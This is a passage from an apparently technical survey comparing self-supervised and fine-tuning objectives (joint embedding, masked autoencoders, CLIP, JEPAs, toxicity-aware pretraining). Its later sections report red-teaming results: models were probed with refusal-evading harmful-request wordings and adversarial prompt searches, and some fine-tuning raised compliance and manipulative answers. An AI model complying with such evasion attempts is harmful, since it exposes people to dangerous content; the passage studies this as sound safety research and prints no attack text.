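If the augmentation alters both components equally, both losses keep the strong nuisance. Joint embedding switches to the signal once the augmentation adds a variance of more than 9 to the nuisance, whereas reconstruction switches only above 153. Reconstruction does better on the weak nuisance in the last row. It drops this nuisance because it is small, while joint embedding keeps it because the augmentation barely changes it.

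Van Assel and colleagues therefore recommend joint embedding when irrelevant variation is strong, or when someone knows which augmentations suit the task. They recommend reconstruction when irrelevant variation is weak and nobody knows which augmentations to use.

Collecting more images does not make up for a badly chosen augmentation, because both scores depend on variances, not on the number of images. By contrast, a linear model trained with enough labeled examples learns to ignore the nuisance under any augmentation, because the nuisance varies among images with the same label. The convergence form therefore fails for the contrastive and reconstructive losses, at least in linear networks with limited capacity.

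To see whether deep networks behave similarly, Van Assel and colleagues measured linear-probe accuracy on images with pixelation, random noise or blur. From the mildest corruption to the most severe, accuracy fell by an average of 25.1% for a masked autoencoder, compared with 10.5% for DINO and 12.4% for BYOL, which are both joint-embedding methods. This fits the theory, although BYOL used a convolutional network and the others used transformers. They also trained a joint-embedding network on foggy images, and its representations separated the classes better when the augmentation included some artificial fog.

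### Whether augmentations bring in new data

MoCo v3 and DINO crop, recolor, blur and flip their training images. People chose these augmentations because a dog is still a dog after all of them. Nothing in the photographs indicates that color is irrelevant, so a defender of the data-dominance claim can argue that joint-embedding models learn from extra information. Kong and colleagues make a related point when they attribute contrastive training's advantage on linear probes to prior knowledge built into the augmentations.

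Substantial evidence supports this objection. He and colleagues cite results showing that, with cropping as the only augmentation, accuracy falls by 13 points for BYOL and 28 points for SimCLR, an early contrastive method. Their masked autoencoder still reached 84.0% after fine-tuning when it was pretrained without augmentation, compared with 84.9% with random crops, although its linear-probe accuracy fell from 73.5% to 65.7%.

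Morningstar, Bijamov and colleagues (2024), in *Augmentations vs Algorithms*, point out that many papers proposing a new training method also introduced new augmentations or a stronger architecture. They put the methods into a common framework and conclude that augmentation diversity and the scale of data and models contributed more to recent progress than the algorithms did. Shekhar's comparison also varied more than the objective. The masked autoencoder trained for 800 passes through ImageNet, mostly with random crops, while MoCo v3 and DINO trained for 300 with the full set of augmentations. DINO also uses extra small crops, and without them its frozen detection score fell from 32.6 to 30.0, just below the masked autoencoder's.

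But augmentation may not have to supply knowledge. *You Don't Need Domain-Specific Data Augmentations When Scaling Self-Supervised Learning* (2024) reports that DINOv2, a successor to DINO, performs strongly without hand-designed changes to color and brightness. In one version, the network wasn't trained to ignore those changes, and the augmentations appeared to help only by enlarging the dataset. They mattered more when training was short. The study covers a single method, so it doesn't show that InfoNCE would do as well.

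Random masks can also provide this kind of variety. Medina Moreira and colleagues trained a medium-sized BERT, a masked language model, on the same text with one fixed mask per passage, ten fixed masks, or a fresh mask each time. Average scores on language tasks were 62.7, 65.8 and 66.4, respectively. Fresh masks helped image models too, but cropping and flipping the images narrowed the gap between fixed and fresh masks.

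Another problem with the objection is that the same augmentation has different effects under different losses. When He and colleagues added color changes to their masked autoencoder's training, its linear-probe accuracy fell from 73.5% to 71.9%. They flipped images at random with or without the color changes, and MoCo v3 and DINO also use random flips. Yet when Shekhar and colleagues used a separate network to generate pictures from each model's representations, the joint-embedding models' pictures faced either way, while the masked autoencoder's always faced the same way as the original. A masked autoencoder has to keep the orientation and colors because it has to reconstruct the flipped or recolored image, whereas joint embedding rewards the network for discarding them.

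The images and the list of augmentations alone do not determine what a network learns, because the loss also specifies what to do with the altered copies. The choice of views is therefore part of the training objective, just as the choice of which words to hide is in masked language modeling. We can't tell from these comparisons how much of the difference comes from InfoNCE or squared error alone. Measuring that would require training with each loss on several sets of augmentations for the same number of passes.

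### Captions as targets or as matches

Captioned photographs avoid much of this problem because the caption can serve as the second view. CLIP, released by OpenAI in 2021, uses a contrastive loss to match each image with its caption. In *Image Captioners Are Scalable Vision Learners Too*, Tschannen, Kumar and colleagues (2023) used the same billion image-caption pairs from the web to train their own version of CLIP and a model that writes captions. They trained each model on 9 billion examples, counting repeats. The smaller CLIP model had 197 million weights and the smaller captioner had 192 million, and they took nearly the same computing time.

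The captioner has an image encoder and a text decoder. The decoder predicts each word of the caption from the image and the words before it. After the first few words, it can often guess the next one without using the image, just as a next-token model in the path-finding puzzle can copy the next node without planning. Tschannen and colleagues therefore trained a second version, CapPa, which for 75% of training examples predicts all the words at once from the image alone. Given ten labeled examples per class, CapPa reached 59.1% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 57.2% for the plain captioner and 59.7% for CLIP.

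CLIP and CapPa were therefore about equally good at general classification, but they differed on more specific tasks. On the same ten-example test, CapPa identified car models with 86.6% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for CLIP, and pet breeds with 86.5%, compared with 80.6%. When the researchers froze each encoder and trained a new text decoder on its output, CapPa scored 62.2% on questions about text in images, and CLIP scored 56.5%. CLIP was better at classifying images without labeled examples, by comparing them with the class names. It also did better with linear probes, but a more flexible probe almost eliminated the difference, as it did with masked autoencoders.

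The largest difference was in sensitivity to word order. Tschannen and colleagues gave the models an image with its correct caption and altered versions of that caption, and checked which one scored highest. On ARO, a benchmark that shuffles a caption's words or swaps the things it describes, the captioner picked the right word order 99.0% of the time and CLIP 37.0%. However, a decoder trained on captions alone scored 98.7%. Most of the wrong captions were unnatural English, so ARO is a weak test of whether a model connects word order with the picture.

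SugarCrepe, a later benchmark, uses altered captions that sound natural, and a model that can't see the image does no better than chance. The captioner still led on all three kinds of alteration:

| Alteration | Captioner | CLIP, same data | NegCLIP | OpenCLIP G/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing a detail | 88.2% | 82.0% | 85.4% | 86.5% |
| Swapping two details | 84.0% | 63.2% | 75.3% | 68.6% |
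| Adding a false detail | 98.9% | 81.9% | 87.3% | 88.4% |

The 21-point gap on swapped details is strong evidence that the objective affects what a model learns, because the first two models trained on the same images and captions. But their architectures also differ. CLIP encodes the caption separately from the image, while the captioner's decoder can attend to the image at every word.

In principle, InfoNCE can teach word order. The optimal score for an image and a caption is proportional to $p(\text{caption} \mid \text{image}) / p(\text{caption})$, and for a photograph of a dog chasing a cat, that ratio is higher for "a dog chasing a cat" than for "a cat chasing a dog". But the loss only compares captions within a training batch. Even among 16,000 captions, another one with the same words in a different order is rare, so a model that treats captions as unordered lists of words can match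 nearly every image to its caption. The captioner's loss scores each word at its position, so it depends on word order for every caption.

NegCLIP, a contrastive model trained to be sensitive to word order, supports this explanation. It scored 75.3% on swapped details, while OpenCLIP G/14, a much larger contrastive model without that training, scored 68.6%. The two models had different training data, so the comparison is rough, but changing the wrong answers in the contrastive task seems to have helped more than making the model larger.

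## Predicting embeddings instead of pixels or words

A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) combines ideas from masked autoencoders, which fill in missing pixels, and contrastive networks, which match the representations of two views. It predicts the network's own representation (embedding) of the missing part of an input instead of the pixels or words. Yann LeCun of Meta proposed the design in 2022, and researchers have since built versions for images (I-JEPA), video (V-JEPA) and text.

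### How a JEPA learns

Dinh and Vo (2026), in *The JEPA Paradox in Language*, set out the standard recipe. Suppose training hides a block of a photograph that covers a dog's head. A context encoder $f_\theta$ processes the visible patches. A target encoder $f_{\bar\theta}$, which is a slowly changing copy of the context encoder, processes the whole photograph and outputs a vector for each patch. A third network, the predictor $g_\phi$, receives the context encoder's output and the position $p_j$ of a hidden patch, and has to produce the target encoder's vector for that patch. The loss is the squared distance between the two vectors, averaged over the set $T$ of hidden positions:

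$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{JEPA}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{j \in T} \big\| g_\phi(f_\theta(x_C), p_j) - f_{\bar\theta}(x)^{(j)} \big\|^2\right]$$

Here $x$ is the whole photograph and $x_C$ is its visible part. A masked autoencoder would have to predict the shade of every patch of fur. A JEPA only has to predict what is in the target encoder's vector, which might be little more than the presence of an ear. The hidden pixels are fixed, but the network produces the target vector, so the target changes as the network learns.

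Predicting embeddings creates a problem that pixel prediction doesn't have. If both encoders output the same vector for every input, the predictor can output that vector too, and the loss is zero. Researchers call this complete collapse. In dimensional collapse, the representations still vary, but only along a few directions.

Collapse also undercuts the main argument for the convergence form of the data-dominance claim. In that argument, models with a perfect loss must agree because they have all matched the data. But a collapsed JEPA has a perfect loss on any dataset and has learned nothing from it. What a working JEPA learns therefore depends on whatever keeps it from collapsing.

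One safeguard is to compare each prediction with the representations of other inputs, as contrastive methods do and as Wang and Sun's model did for reversed facts. I-JEPA and V-JEPA instead rely on the slowly updated target encoder. The loss never adjusts the target encoder's weights $\bar\theta$ directly. After each step, they move a small part of the way toward the context encoder's weights:

$$\bar\theta \leftarrow \tau\bar\theta + (1-\tau)\theta$$

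With $\tau = 0.996$, the value Dinh and Vo used, the target encoder would need about 170 steps to close half the gap. Gradient descent therefore can't lower the loss by moving the targets toward the predictions. This makes collapse less likely but doesn't rule it out, since the collapsed solution still has zero loss. The V-JEPA recipe stops training before the learning rate becomes very low, because the encoders would otherwise partly collapse.

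Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*, replaced these devices with an explicit penalty. They proved that, for a broad family of later tasks, the best distribution for the representations is an isotropic Gaussian, a bell curve with the same spread in every direction. Checking a distribution in hundreds of dimensions is hard, so their regularizer, SIGReg, projects the representations onto random directions and tests whether the numbers along each one follow a standard bell curve. It draws new directions at every step. The full loss is

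$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LeJEPA}} = (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \lambda\,\text{SIGReg}$$

with $\lambda = 0.05$ as the recommended weight. A constant output has no spread in any direction, so SIGReg penalizes it heavily. LeJEPA needs neither a target encoder nor a predictor. Its prediction term just pulls the representations of several crops of an image toward the average for the largest crops. A linear probe on a large LeJEPA model classified 79% of ImageNet images correctly.

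SIGReg doesn't fully solve the problem either. Like many such methods, LeJEPA applies its loss to the output of an extra module that researchers discard after training. Demirel, Dominé and colleagues (2026) found in *λ-JEPA* that the representation fed into this module can still vary in only a few directions. For example, if a representation is $(X, 0)$, with $X$ equal to −1, 0 or 1, it varies in only one direction, but the extra module can turn it into $(X, |X|)$, which varies in two. Penalizing the representation itself improved results over LeJEPA on ImageNet, and the same method beat V-JEPA 2, Meta's 2025 successor to V-JEPA, on two video benchmarks.

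### Why noisy features fade

A JEPA's loss usually has a prediction term and a regularizer. *Predictive Closure* (2026) points out that neither specifies which features the representation should contain. *How JEPA Avoids Noisy Features* (Littwin, Saremi et al., 2024) works out which features a linear network learns.

Let $x$ be the visible part of an input and $y$ the hidden part. For each feature, let $s$ be the covariance between its values in $x$ and $y$, and let $\sigma^2$ be its variance in $x$. The regression coefficient $\rho = s/\sigma^2$ measures how well the visible value predicts the hidden one. A big but noisy feature can have a high $s$ and a low $\rho$. If $w$ is the strength with which an encoder of $L$ layers represents the feature, then under training from small, suitably aligned weights it changes as

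$$\frac{dw}{dt} = s\,w^{2-1/L} - \frac{s}{\rho}\,w^3 \;\;\text{(reconstruction)} \qquad \frac{dw}{dt} = s\,w^{3-1/L} - \frac{s}{\rho}\,w^3 \;\;\text{(JEPA)}$$

The equations differ only in one exponent. The extra factor of $w$ arises because a JEPA's target is itself an encoding, so a feature that the encoder barely represents also barely appears in the target. Setting each equation to zero gives the final strengths, $\rho^{L/(L+1)}$ for reconstruction and $\rho^L$ for the JEPA. With five layers, two invented features would end up like this:

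| Feature | $s$ | $\rho$ | Final strength, reconstruction | Final strength, JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large and noisy | 4 | 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.03 |
| Small and steady | 1 | 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.59 |

Reconstruction leaves the steady feature 1.6 times as strong as the noisy one, and the JEPA leaves it 19 times as strong. In this model, adding layers widens the gap. With ten layers, the JEPA's ratio would be over 350, while the ratio for reconstruction would stay below 1.8.

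The two kinds of network also learn features in a different order. Littwin and colleagues trained both on data in which the features with the highest covariance had the lowest regression coefficients. The reconstructing network learned the high-covariance features first, and the JEPA learned them last. If training stops early, the two could have learned almost entirely different features from the same data.

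The theory assumes that features don't mix and that both objectives can learn the same features. Real images are unlikely to satisfy these assumptions. A weak feature is still present, and a linear probe can scale it up. The theory is consistent with that of Van Assel and colleagues, in which joint embedding depends less on a component's size than reconstruction does.

### When the unpredictable part matters

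Ignoring noise is useful only if the noise is irrelevant to the task. In *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features*, Pendharkar (2026) tested what happens when the noise is relevant, using artificial videos with 12-by-12-pixel frames. The background moved in a regular pattern, while a patch in one corner turned on or off at random. The patch determined which action would earn a reward. All the networks had the same encoder but different training objectives.

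After training, a linear probe could read the patch from the reconstructing network's representation 100% of the time, but from the JEPA's only 51% of the time, which is about chance. The JEPA's representation still varied along many directions, so it hadn't collapsed. The patch was easy to see but didn't help predict the next frame, so representing it would not have lowered the loss. When Pendharkar made the patch more predictable, the JEPA did represent it.

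Enlarging the representation from 16 to 1,024 numbers raised the probe's accuracy only from 51% to 56%. Adding a loss for predicting rewards helped more, even when only 2% of the steps had a reward label, but those labels are new data. The comparison is cleanly matched, and the larger representation did not close the gap. However, the videos are far simpler than natural ones, and Pendharkar designed them to expose the failure.

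A predictable feature can also be poorly encoded. *Shared Is Not Enough* (Kakati, 2026) trained small encoders with I-JEPA, SimCLR and BYOL on the same pairs of simulated views, with one factor shared between the views in each pair. When I-JEPA's predictor was half as wide and deep as the encoder, its median readability score for this factor was only about 40% of SimCLR's. When Kakati widened the predictor to match the encoder, I-JEPA beat both other methods at every random seed. The ranking of the objectives therefore depended on the width of the predictor, which researchers normally discard when they use the encoder for image features.

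### Surprise at impossible videos

The best-known behavioral evidence for embedding prediction comes from *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025), which adapted a test that psychologists use with infants. Each model received pairs of clips that were alike except that one showed something impossible, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and is gone when the screen lifts.

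V-JEPA was not trained on this task. To score a clip, it encodes the frames so far and predicts the representation of the frames that follow. Garrido and colleagues call the distance between the predicted and actual representations the model's surprise, and average it over the clip. The model gets a pair right if its surprise is higher for the impossible clip.

V-JEPA was right on 98% of pairs in IntPhys, which uses simulated scenes. It was right on 66% in GRASP, which also uses simulated scenes and tests ten physical properties, and 62% in InfLevel, which uses filmed objects. On IntPhys's private test set, it got 0.3% of the pairs about whether objects persist wrong, compared with 12.5% for people recruited online. Versions with a smaller encoder did no better than untrained networks on collisions, color changes, or whether solid objects can pass through each other.

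The researchers compared V-JEPA with VideoMAEv2, which predicts missing pixels, and with two multimodal language models, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro. These three other models scored only slightly above untrained networks. None of the three had the same training data as V-JEPA. VideoMAEv2 was trained on different videos, and the language models learned mostly from text and were never trained to predict video.

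The researchers also tested the language models differently. These models couldn't produce a surprise score, so the researchers asked them in words which clip was impossible. They counted it as an error when Gemini declined to choose, which happened 10–15% of the time. Both language models date from 2024. VideoMAEv2 had the same test as V-JEPA, but its prediction error also includes texture and lighting, which could hide the effect of a vanished ball. The results show that V-JEPA can detect some violations of physics, but they can't show that the other models failed because their objectives were different.

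The study's controlled comparisons were between versions of V-JEPA. Hiding random patches instead of large blocks lowered the IntPhys score by only about 5 points, although it lowered video classification accuracy by about 20. The choice of training videos mattered more. A model trained only on Something-Something-v2, about 200,000 short clips of hand movements and similar actions, scored close to chance, while one trained only on instructional videos did best of the three datasets tested. Dataset size doesn't seem to explain this, since 128 hours of the instructional videos were enough for over 70% accuracy on every property. These comparisons support the claim that data matters more than the objective, at least among the ways of hiding video that the study tested.

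### Whether pixel prediction catches up

One can argue that pixel prediction learns the same things as embedding prediction but needs more scale. Balls that roll behind screens usually come out again, so a model that predicted every pixel of natural video perfectly would have to represent hidden objects. Garrido and colleagues accept that pixel predictors might learn physics, and suggest that larger video generators could benefit from learning it.

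The usual case for JEPAs is compatible with this. *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) says that predicting pixels or tokens in images scales impressively but typically learns lower-level features than joint-embedding methods do. It also says that I-JEPA learns more meaningful features than pixel prediction does, without the hand-designed augmentations that contrastive methods need. Littwin and colleagues add that JEPAs often classify images better after fewer training steps. Longer training could erase an advantage in speed. Medina Moreira and colleagues also proved, for masked linear autoencoders, that pixel prediction does not always favor noise.

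In *Mask-Supervised Object-Centric Representation Learning with LeJEPA*, Geusen and Konukoglu (2026) compare two vision transformers of the same size on the same photographs, from the COCO dataset. They froze both models for testing.

| Test | Masked autoencoder | LeJEPA |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying ImageNet images | 47.9% | 47.2% |
| Labeling each region of a scene | 36.5 | 34.3 |
| Recognizing a particular object again | 64.4% | 60.9% |
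| Tracking objects through video | 57.7 | 62.6 |

The masked autoencoder beat LeJEPA on six of the study's seven measures, all except tracking. But it had trained for 2,000 passes through the photographs and LeJEPA for only 300. The result is consistent with the view that pixel prediction catches up given enough training, but it doesn't show how the two methods compare at equal compute. Both models were far behind DINOv2, which scored 78.7% on ImageNet after training on at least a thousand times as many images.

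Increasing model size may help pixel-predicting models catch up with embedding-predicting ones, but not the other way around. A pixel loss penalizes a network for leaving out anything that would help the prediction, so a larger network can lower its loss by representing more. An embedding loss doesn't penalize a network for dropping something it can't predict, and in Pendharkar's experiment a larger representation still left the patch out. To test this on natural video, researchers would have to train both kinds of model at several sizes on the same footage, then probe them for physics and fine detail.

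### Many right answers in text

Embedding prediction alone has done much worse on text. Dinh and Vo trained a text JEPA, a masked language model (BERT) and BYOL on the same 3 million sentences with the same type of encoder. They froze the encoders and tested them on judging whether a film review is positive and whether one sentence follows from another. Guessing would score 50% on the first task and about 33% on the second.

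| Training | Film reviews | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Masked language modeling | 81.9% | 59.7% |
| BYOL, some words replaced | 61.8% | 44.0% |
| BYOL, some words hidden | 50.2% | 34.3% |
| Text JEPA | 50.0% | 33.3% |

Dinh and Vo attribute the failure to squared error, which rewards predicting the average. If $z$ is the target vector and $c$ the context, the loss splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|g(c) - z\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|g(c) - \mathbb{E}[z \mid c]\big\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\operatorname{Var}(z \mid c)$$

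A better predictor can shrink only the first part of the loss. The second part is the spread among the embeddings of the answers that fit the context. Suppose "hot" and "cold" are equally likely to complete "The coffee is too _". If the target encoder represents them as 1 and −1, the best prediction is 0 and the loss is 1. If it represents them as 0.1 and −0.1, the loss falls to 0.01. The network can thus lower its loss by making the two words more alike. A masked language model gives each word a probability of one half and can't lower its loss by merging them, because the text itself fixes the targets. In a photograph, a hidden patch is usually easier to predict from its surroundings than a hidden word is in a text.

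The two BYOL results fit this account, since replacing words leaves fewer gaps to guess than hiding them. But the replacements came from an already trained BERT, so they may have passed on some of what BERT had learned. Dinh and Vo also compared their text JEPA with an I-JEPA during training. Just before the text model became unstable, the estimated spread of its targets was about twice as large as the I-JEPA's. That comparison is weaker, because they estimated the spread from alternative words for text and from altered patches for images.

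Embedding prediction may still work for language despite this result. The survey *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025) describes data2vec, an earlier method that predicts representations of masked input, as competitive on text, images and speech.

LLM-JEPA, which Hai Huang, LeCun and Balestriero introduced in 2025, avoids the problem by keeping next-token prediction. It treats a description and the code that carries it out as two views of the same content, and adds a term for predicting one embedding from the other:

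$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CLM}} + \lambda\, d\big(g(f(\text{description})),\, f(\text{code})\big)$$

where $d$ is a distance between vectors. The survey reports significant gains over ordinary fine-tuning for Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models on writing search patterns and database queries from English descriptions and on grade-school math. The extra term needs no text beyond the pairs themselves, so it is a change of objective. But it does need pairs, and most text has no second version with the same meaning. According to *Semantic Step Prediction* (2026), a later method called *Semantic Tube Prediction* (2026) was an attempt to remove this requirement.

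Pu, Fan and Lian (2026) argue in *ER-JEPA* that LLM-JEPA can closely align the embeddings of its two views and still predict inaccurately. Their version stores training pairs and retrieves relevant ones at each step for extra training. It outperformed LLM-JEPA on four datasets. Because the extra training covers predicting tokens as well as embeddings, the repetition may have contributed as much to the improvement as the embedding loss did.

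## Fine-tuning, classification and control from the same examples

Many training sets add information to the raw text or images, such as a quality score for each sentence, a label for each photograph or a record of how each attempt at a task turned out. Different losses can use this information differently, which affects, for example, how often a model writes insults or which requests it refuses. But if one loss uses a score and another ignores it, the two models have arguably learned from different data.

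### Scoring toxic text during pretraining

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak, Shi and colleagues trained models with 124 million weights on 1.95 million documents, about 3.3 billion tokens. An existing classifier estimated how likely each sentence was to be toxic. The researchers compared ordinary next-token training with five methods that used these scores.

An invented example shows how three of these methods work. Suppose a context has two possible next words in the training text, an insult 10% of the time and a harmless word 90% of the time. The insult has a score of −1 and the harmless word a score of 0. If $p$ is the probability the model gives to the word that occurred, a model that minimizes each loss behaves like this:

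| Training | Loss on the harmless word | Loss on the insult | How often the model writes the insult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token | $-\ln p$ | $-\ln p$ | 10% |
| Reward-weighted | $-\ln p$ | $-e^{-1}\ln p$ | 3.9% |
| Unlikelihood | $-\ln p$ | $-\ln(1-p)$ | 0% |
| Conditional | $-\ln p$, after a "good" tag | $-\ln p$, after a "bad" tag | 0% after a "good" tag |

Reward-weighted training multiplies the loss by $e^{R/\beta}$, where $R$ is the score and $\beta$ is set to 1 here. Unlikelihood training penalizes the model for assigning high probability to the insult. Conditional training keeps the ordinary loss but puts a tag before each sentence, and the user then prompts the model with the "good" tag. The first three models would still differ with more training text, because their losses have different optima.

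The two remaining methods were filtering and a variant of reward weighting. Filtering drops documents with low average scores and repeats the rest, while the variant compares each score with the model's estimate of it.

Korbak and colleagues had the same classifier rate 4,096 samples from each model. The average toxicity score was 0.0141 after next-token training and 0.0011 after conditional training. Conditional training also did about as well as next-token training on language tasks. Filtering also did well. Unlikelihood training greatly reduced toxicity but did badly at predicting the last word of a passage, and the two reward-weighted methods reduced toxicity only slightly. Every model's output became more toxic as an automated adversary searched for prompts that would elicit toxic text.

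The comparison with next-token training doesn't hold the data fixed, because the scores come from a classifier trained on human ratings of comments. Unlikelihood and reward-weighted training are better matched because both used the same documents and scores. The difference between them therefore comes from the loss and its settings. Using the same classifier for training and testing may have exaggerated all the gains, since a model could learn to avoid whatever that classifier scores poorly.

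Korbak and colleagues also varied when conditional training began. In a test on leaks of personal information, they showed the models the same text in the same order. The leak score was 0.0013 when conditional training lasted the whole run, 0.0018 when it covered only the second half, and 0.0023 when it covered only the last tenth. As with Touchent and de la Clergerie's encoders, the earlier objective still affected the model after training switched to another.

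### What followed

Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) made a tighter comparison in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*. They took a 1-billion-parameter model near the end of pretraining and trained it on another 4 billion tokens, about 5% of them from Reddit documents that had failed a toxicity filter. They trained one version with the ordinary loss throughout. For another, they set the loss to zero on sentences a classifier had flagged but left those sentences in the context, so the model still used them to predict the text that followed.

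The version trained with the ordinary loss wrote significantly more toxic text and was worse at recognizing toxicity, as measured by a linear probe. Both versions were trained on the same kinds of documents, and the classifier's flags were the only extra information. Removing the flagged sentences from the dataset instead of from the loss did not improve the model's recognition of toxicity, so the two methods are not equivalent.

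*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) gives a reason to keep some toxic text in pretraining data. It reports that adding such text made the base model more toxic, but made it less toxic once researchers steered it away from toxic output. Removing text can still work well when the aim is to keep a model from learning a subject. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) found that filtering out individual medical tokens removed medical ability with less harm to other abilities than filtering out whole documents.

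Two later studies let us compare changing the text with changing the training method. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) measured how often models with 1.7 billion weights complied with harmful requests after fine-tuning on math. Models pretrained on ordinary web text complied 38.8% of the time. Training only on the safest documents raised the rate to 43.8%, while rewriting harmful passages and adding refusals and moral lessons lowered it to 20.0%. Also tagging unsafe text during pretraining lowered it to about 8%, so changes to the text account for roughly 60% of the total improvement. Adding the tags only during fine-tuning gave a rate of about 30%.

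Starting safety interventions earlier is not always better, however. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) kept the data sources and interventions fixed and started the interventions after 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining. With standard text generation, the later starts often produced the most robust models. Starting at 0% worked better when the generation method steered toward safe text.

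In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) used a stronger model to rewrite unsafe passages and to judge possible continuations. They trained models with 1.4 billion weights from scratch. The last column of the table shows how often a judge preferred each model's text over text from a fully pretrained model of the same size.

| Training | Safety score | Preferred for quality |
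|---|---|---|
| Next-token, original text | 85.2 | 1.3% |
| Next-token, rewritten text | 96.7 | 1.6% |
| Learning from the better of the rewrite and the model's own attempt | 97.5 | 32.4% |

Rewriting the text produced nearly all of the safety gain, and changing the training method produced nearly all of the quality gain. But the new method also changed what the model learned from, because the model's own attempts are new text and the judge's choices contain information that the original documents don't. The same caveat applies to the team's experiments with an already pretrained model. Further training on one collection of documents gave that model a safety score of 75.5 with the next-token loss and 91.1 with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that a judge prefers.

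Conditional training has since grown from two tags to thousands. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) used web addresses as tags and found that prompting with Wikipedia's address lowered toxicity more in a model trained with these tags than in one trained without them. In *Steerable by Design* (2026), Castillo, Liu and colleagues trained a 412-million-weight model that receives descriptions of the upcoming text through a separate encoder. The descriptions are drawn from a vocabulary of 2,074 features. They compared this model with an ordinary 399-million-weight decoder trained on the same text with the same recipe.

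Castillo and colleagues rated how strongly each model's replies expressed a requested concept, on a scale from 0 to 2, after an adversary had tried to undo the steering. The model with the separate encoder scored 1.25 to 1.50, and the ordinary decoder scored at most 0.83. But the features come from another model's analysis of the same text that the new model has to predict, so they contain information that the preceding words do not, which the researchers call "controlled information leakage". The comparison is good evidence for the whole method, but it doesn't show how much of the difference is due to the objective, the extra information or the architecture.

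### Six ways to fine-tune

In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) used six methods to fine-tune chat models on harmless material, such as math problems and legal questions. They kept the questions, starting models and optimizer settings the same across methods, and every method trained only a small set of added weights.

To test safety, the researchers sent the models harmful requests in standard wordings designed to get around refusals, and used a classifier to count how often the models complied. The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 after fine-tuning on grade-school math. Each figure is an average over training runs of different lengths.

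| Method | What it adds to the questions and answers | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Nothing | 8.5 ± 1.2% |
| KL-regularized fine-tuning | A penalty for departing from the original model's predictions | 11.5 ± 1.6% |
| Direct preference optimization (DPO) | Rejected answers | 9.1 ± 1.3% |
| Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) | Rejected answers | 6.8 ± 1.0% |
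| Conditional fine-tuning | Tags for safe and unsafe behavior | 9.5 ± 1.4% |
| Inoculation prompting | Instructions to misbehave, in half of the prompts | 10.1 ± 1.4% |

Inoculation prompting is meant to tie bad behavior to an explicit instruction, so that the model behaves well when the instruction is absent.

The methods gave similar safety results with 25,000 to 50,000 training tokens but diverged from 200,000 tokens. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO lost safety fastest, and ORPO ended up safest. After 800,000 tokens, harmful requests succeeded 8.7% of the time with ORPO and 9.3% with inoculation prompting, but math accuracy was only 60.0% with ORPO, compared with 73.5% with inoculation prompting. Across five models from three families, the results clustered by model after 25,000 tokens and began to cluster by method after 400,000.

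The six methods did not all use the same data, as the table's middle column shows. The rejected answers included unsafe ones, so DPO and ORPO had examples of what to avoid, which supervised fine-tuning lacked. The two closely matched pairs are DPO and ORPO, which both learn from preferred and rejected answers, and supervised and KL-regularized fine-tuning, which both learn from the plain answers.

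DPO and ORPO differ in whether they reward the preferred answer for being likely in its own right. If $y^+$ is the preferred answer to question $x$, $y^-$ is the rejected one, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, Vennemeyer and colleagues write the losses as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta \ln \frac{p(y^+ \mid x)}{p(y^- \mid x)}\right) \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = -\ln p(y^+ \mid x) - \lambda \ln \sigma\!\left(\ln \frac{p(y^+ \mid x)}{p(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

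where $\beta$ and $\lambda$ are settings. Suppose the two answers start with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.05, and both fall to a tenth of that. The ratio is still 10, so the DPO loss doesn't change. ORPO's first term rises from 0.69 to 3.00, which discourages the model from drifting in this way. Vennemeyer and colleagues suggest that this anchoring explains ORPO's better safety, but they did not test the explanation.

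The evidence on KL regularization is inconsistent. The paper's abstract lists it with ORPO as a method that substantially limits the loss of safety, yet it has the highest rate in the table. Its interval (9.9% to 13.1%) is entirely above the one for supervised fine-tuning (7.3% to 9.7%). Averaging over short and long runs could hide a benefit that appears only late in training, but it wouldn't by itself make KL regularization look worse than having no penalty. The paper also prints the penalty with a minus sign, which would reward the model for departing from the original, but this is probably a misprint.

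On the other three datasets, the six averages lie between 10.8% and 12.4% and all the intervals overlap. The evidence that the methods differ in safety therefore comes mainly from the longer training runs.

A personality test showed clearer differences between the methods. Vennemeyer and colleagues measured how often the models gave answers typical of narcissism, manipulativeness or psychopathy. After 400,000 to 800,000 tokens, such answers had become more common with supervised fine-tuning, DPO and inoculation prompting, but had not changed significantly in frequency with ORPO or KL regularization. This is expected for KL regularization, because its loss penalizes changes in the model's predictions. The result also counts against the convergence form of the data-dominance claim, because the gap between two methods with the same examples grew with more training. But the longest run was only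 800,000 tokens, so the result doesn't show what would happen with far more data.

### Classifiers and misleading cues

In the Waterbirds dataset, most waterbirds appear in front of water and most land birds in front of land. A classifier can therefore do well in training by relying on the background, but then misclassify a duck in a forest. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, tested whether a different loss would make classifiers rely less on such cues.

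An ordinary, or discriminative, classifier learns $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of label $y$ given image $x$. A generative classifier learns $p(x \mid y)$, how likely the image is given the label, and chooses the label that maximizes $p(x \mid y)\,p(y)$. Li and colleagues used diffusion models to estimate $p(x \mid y)$ by adding noise to the image and comparing how well the models remove it given each label.

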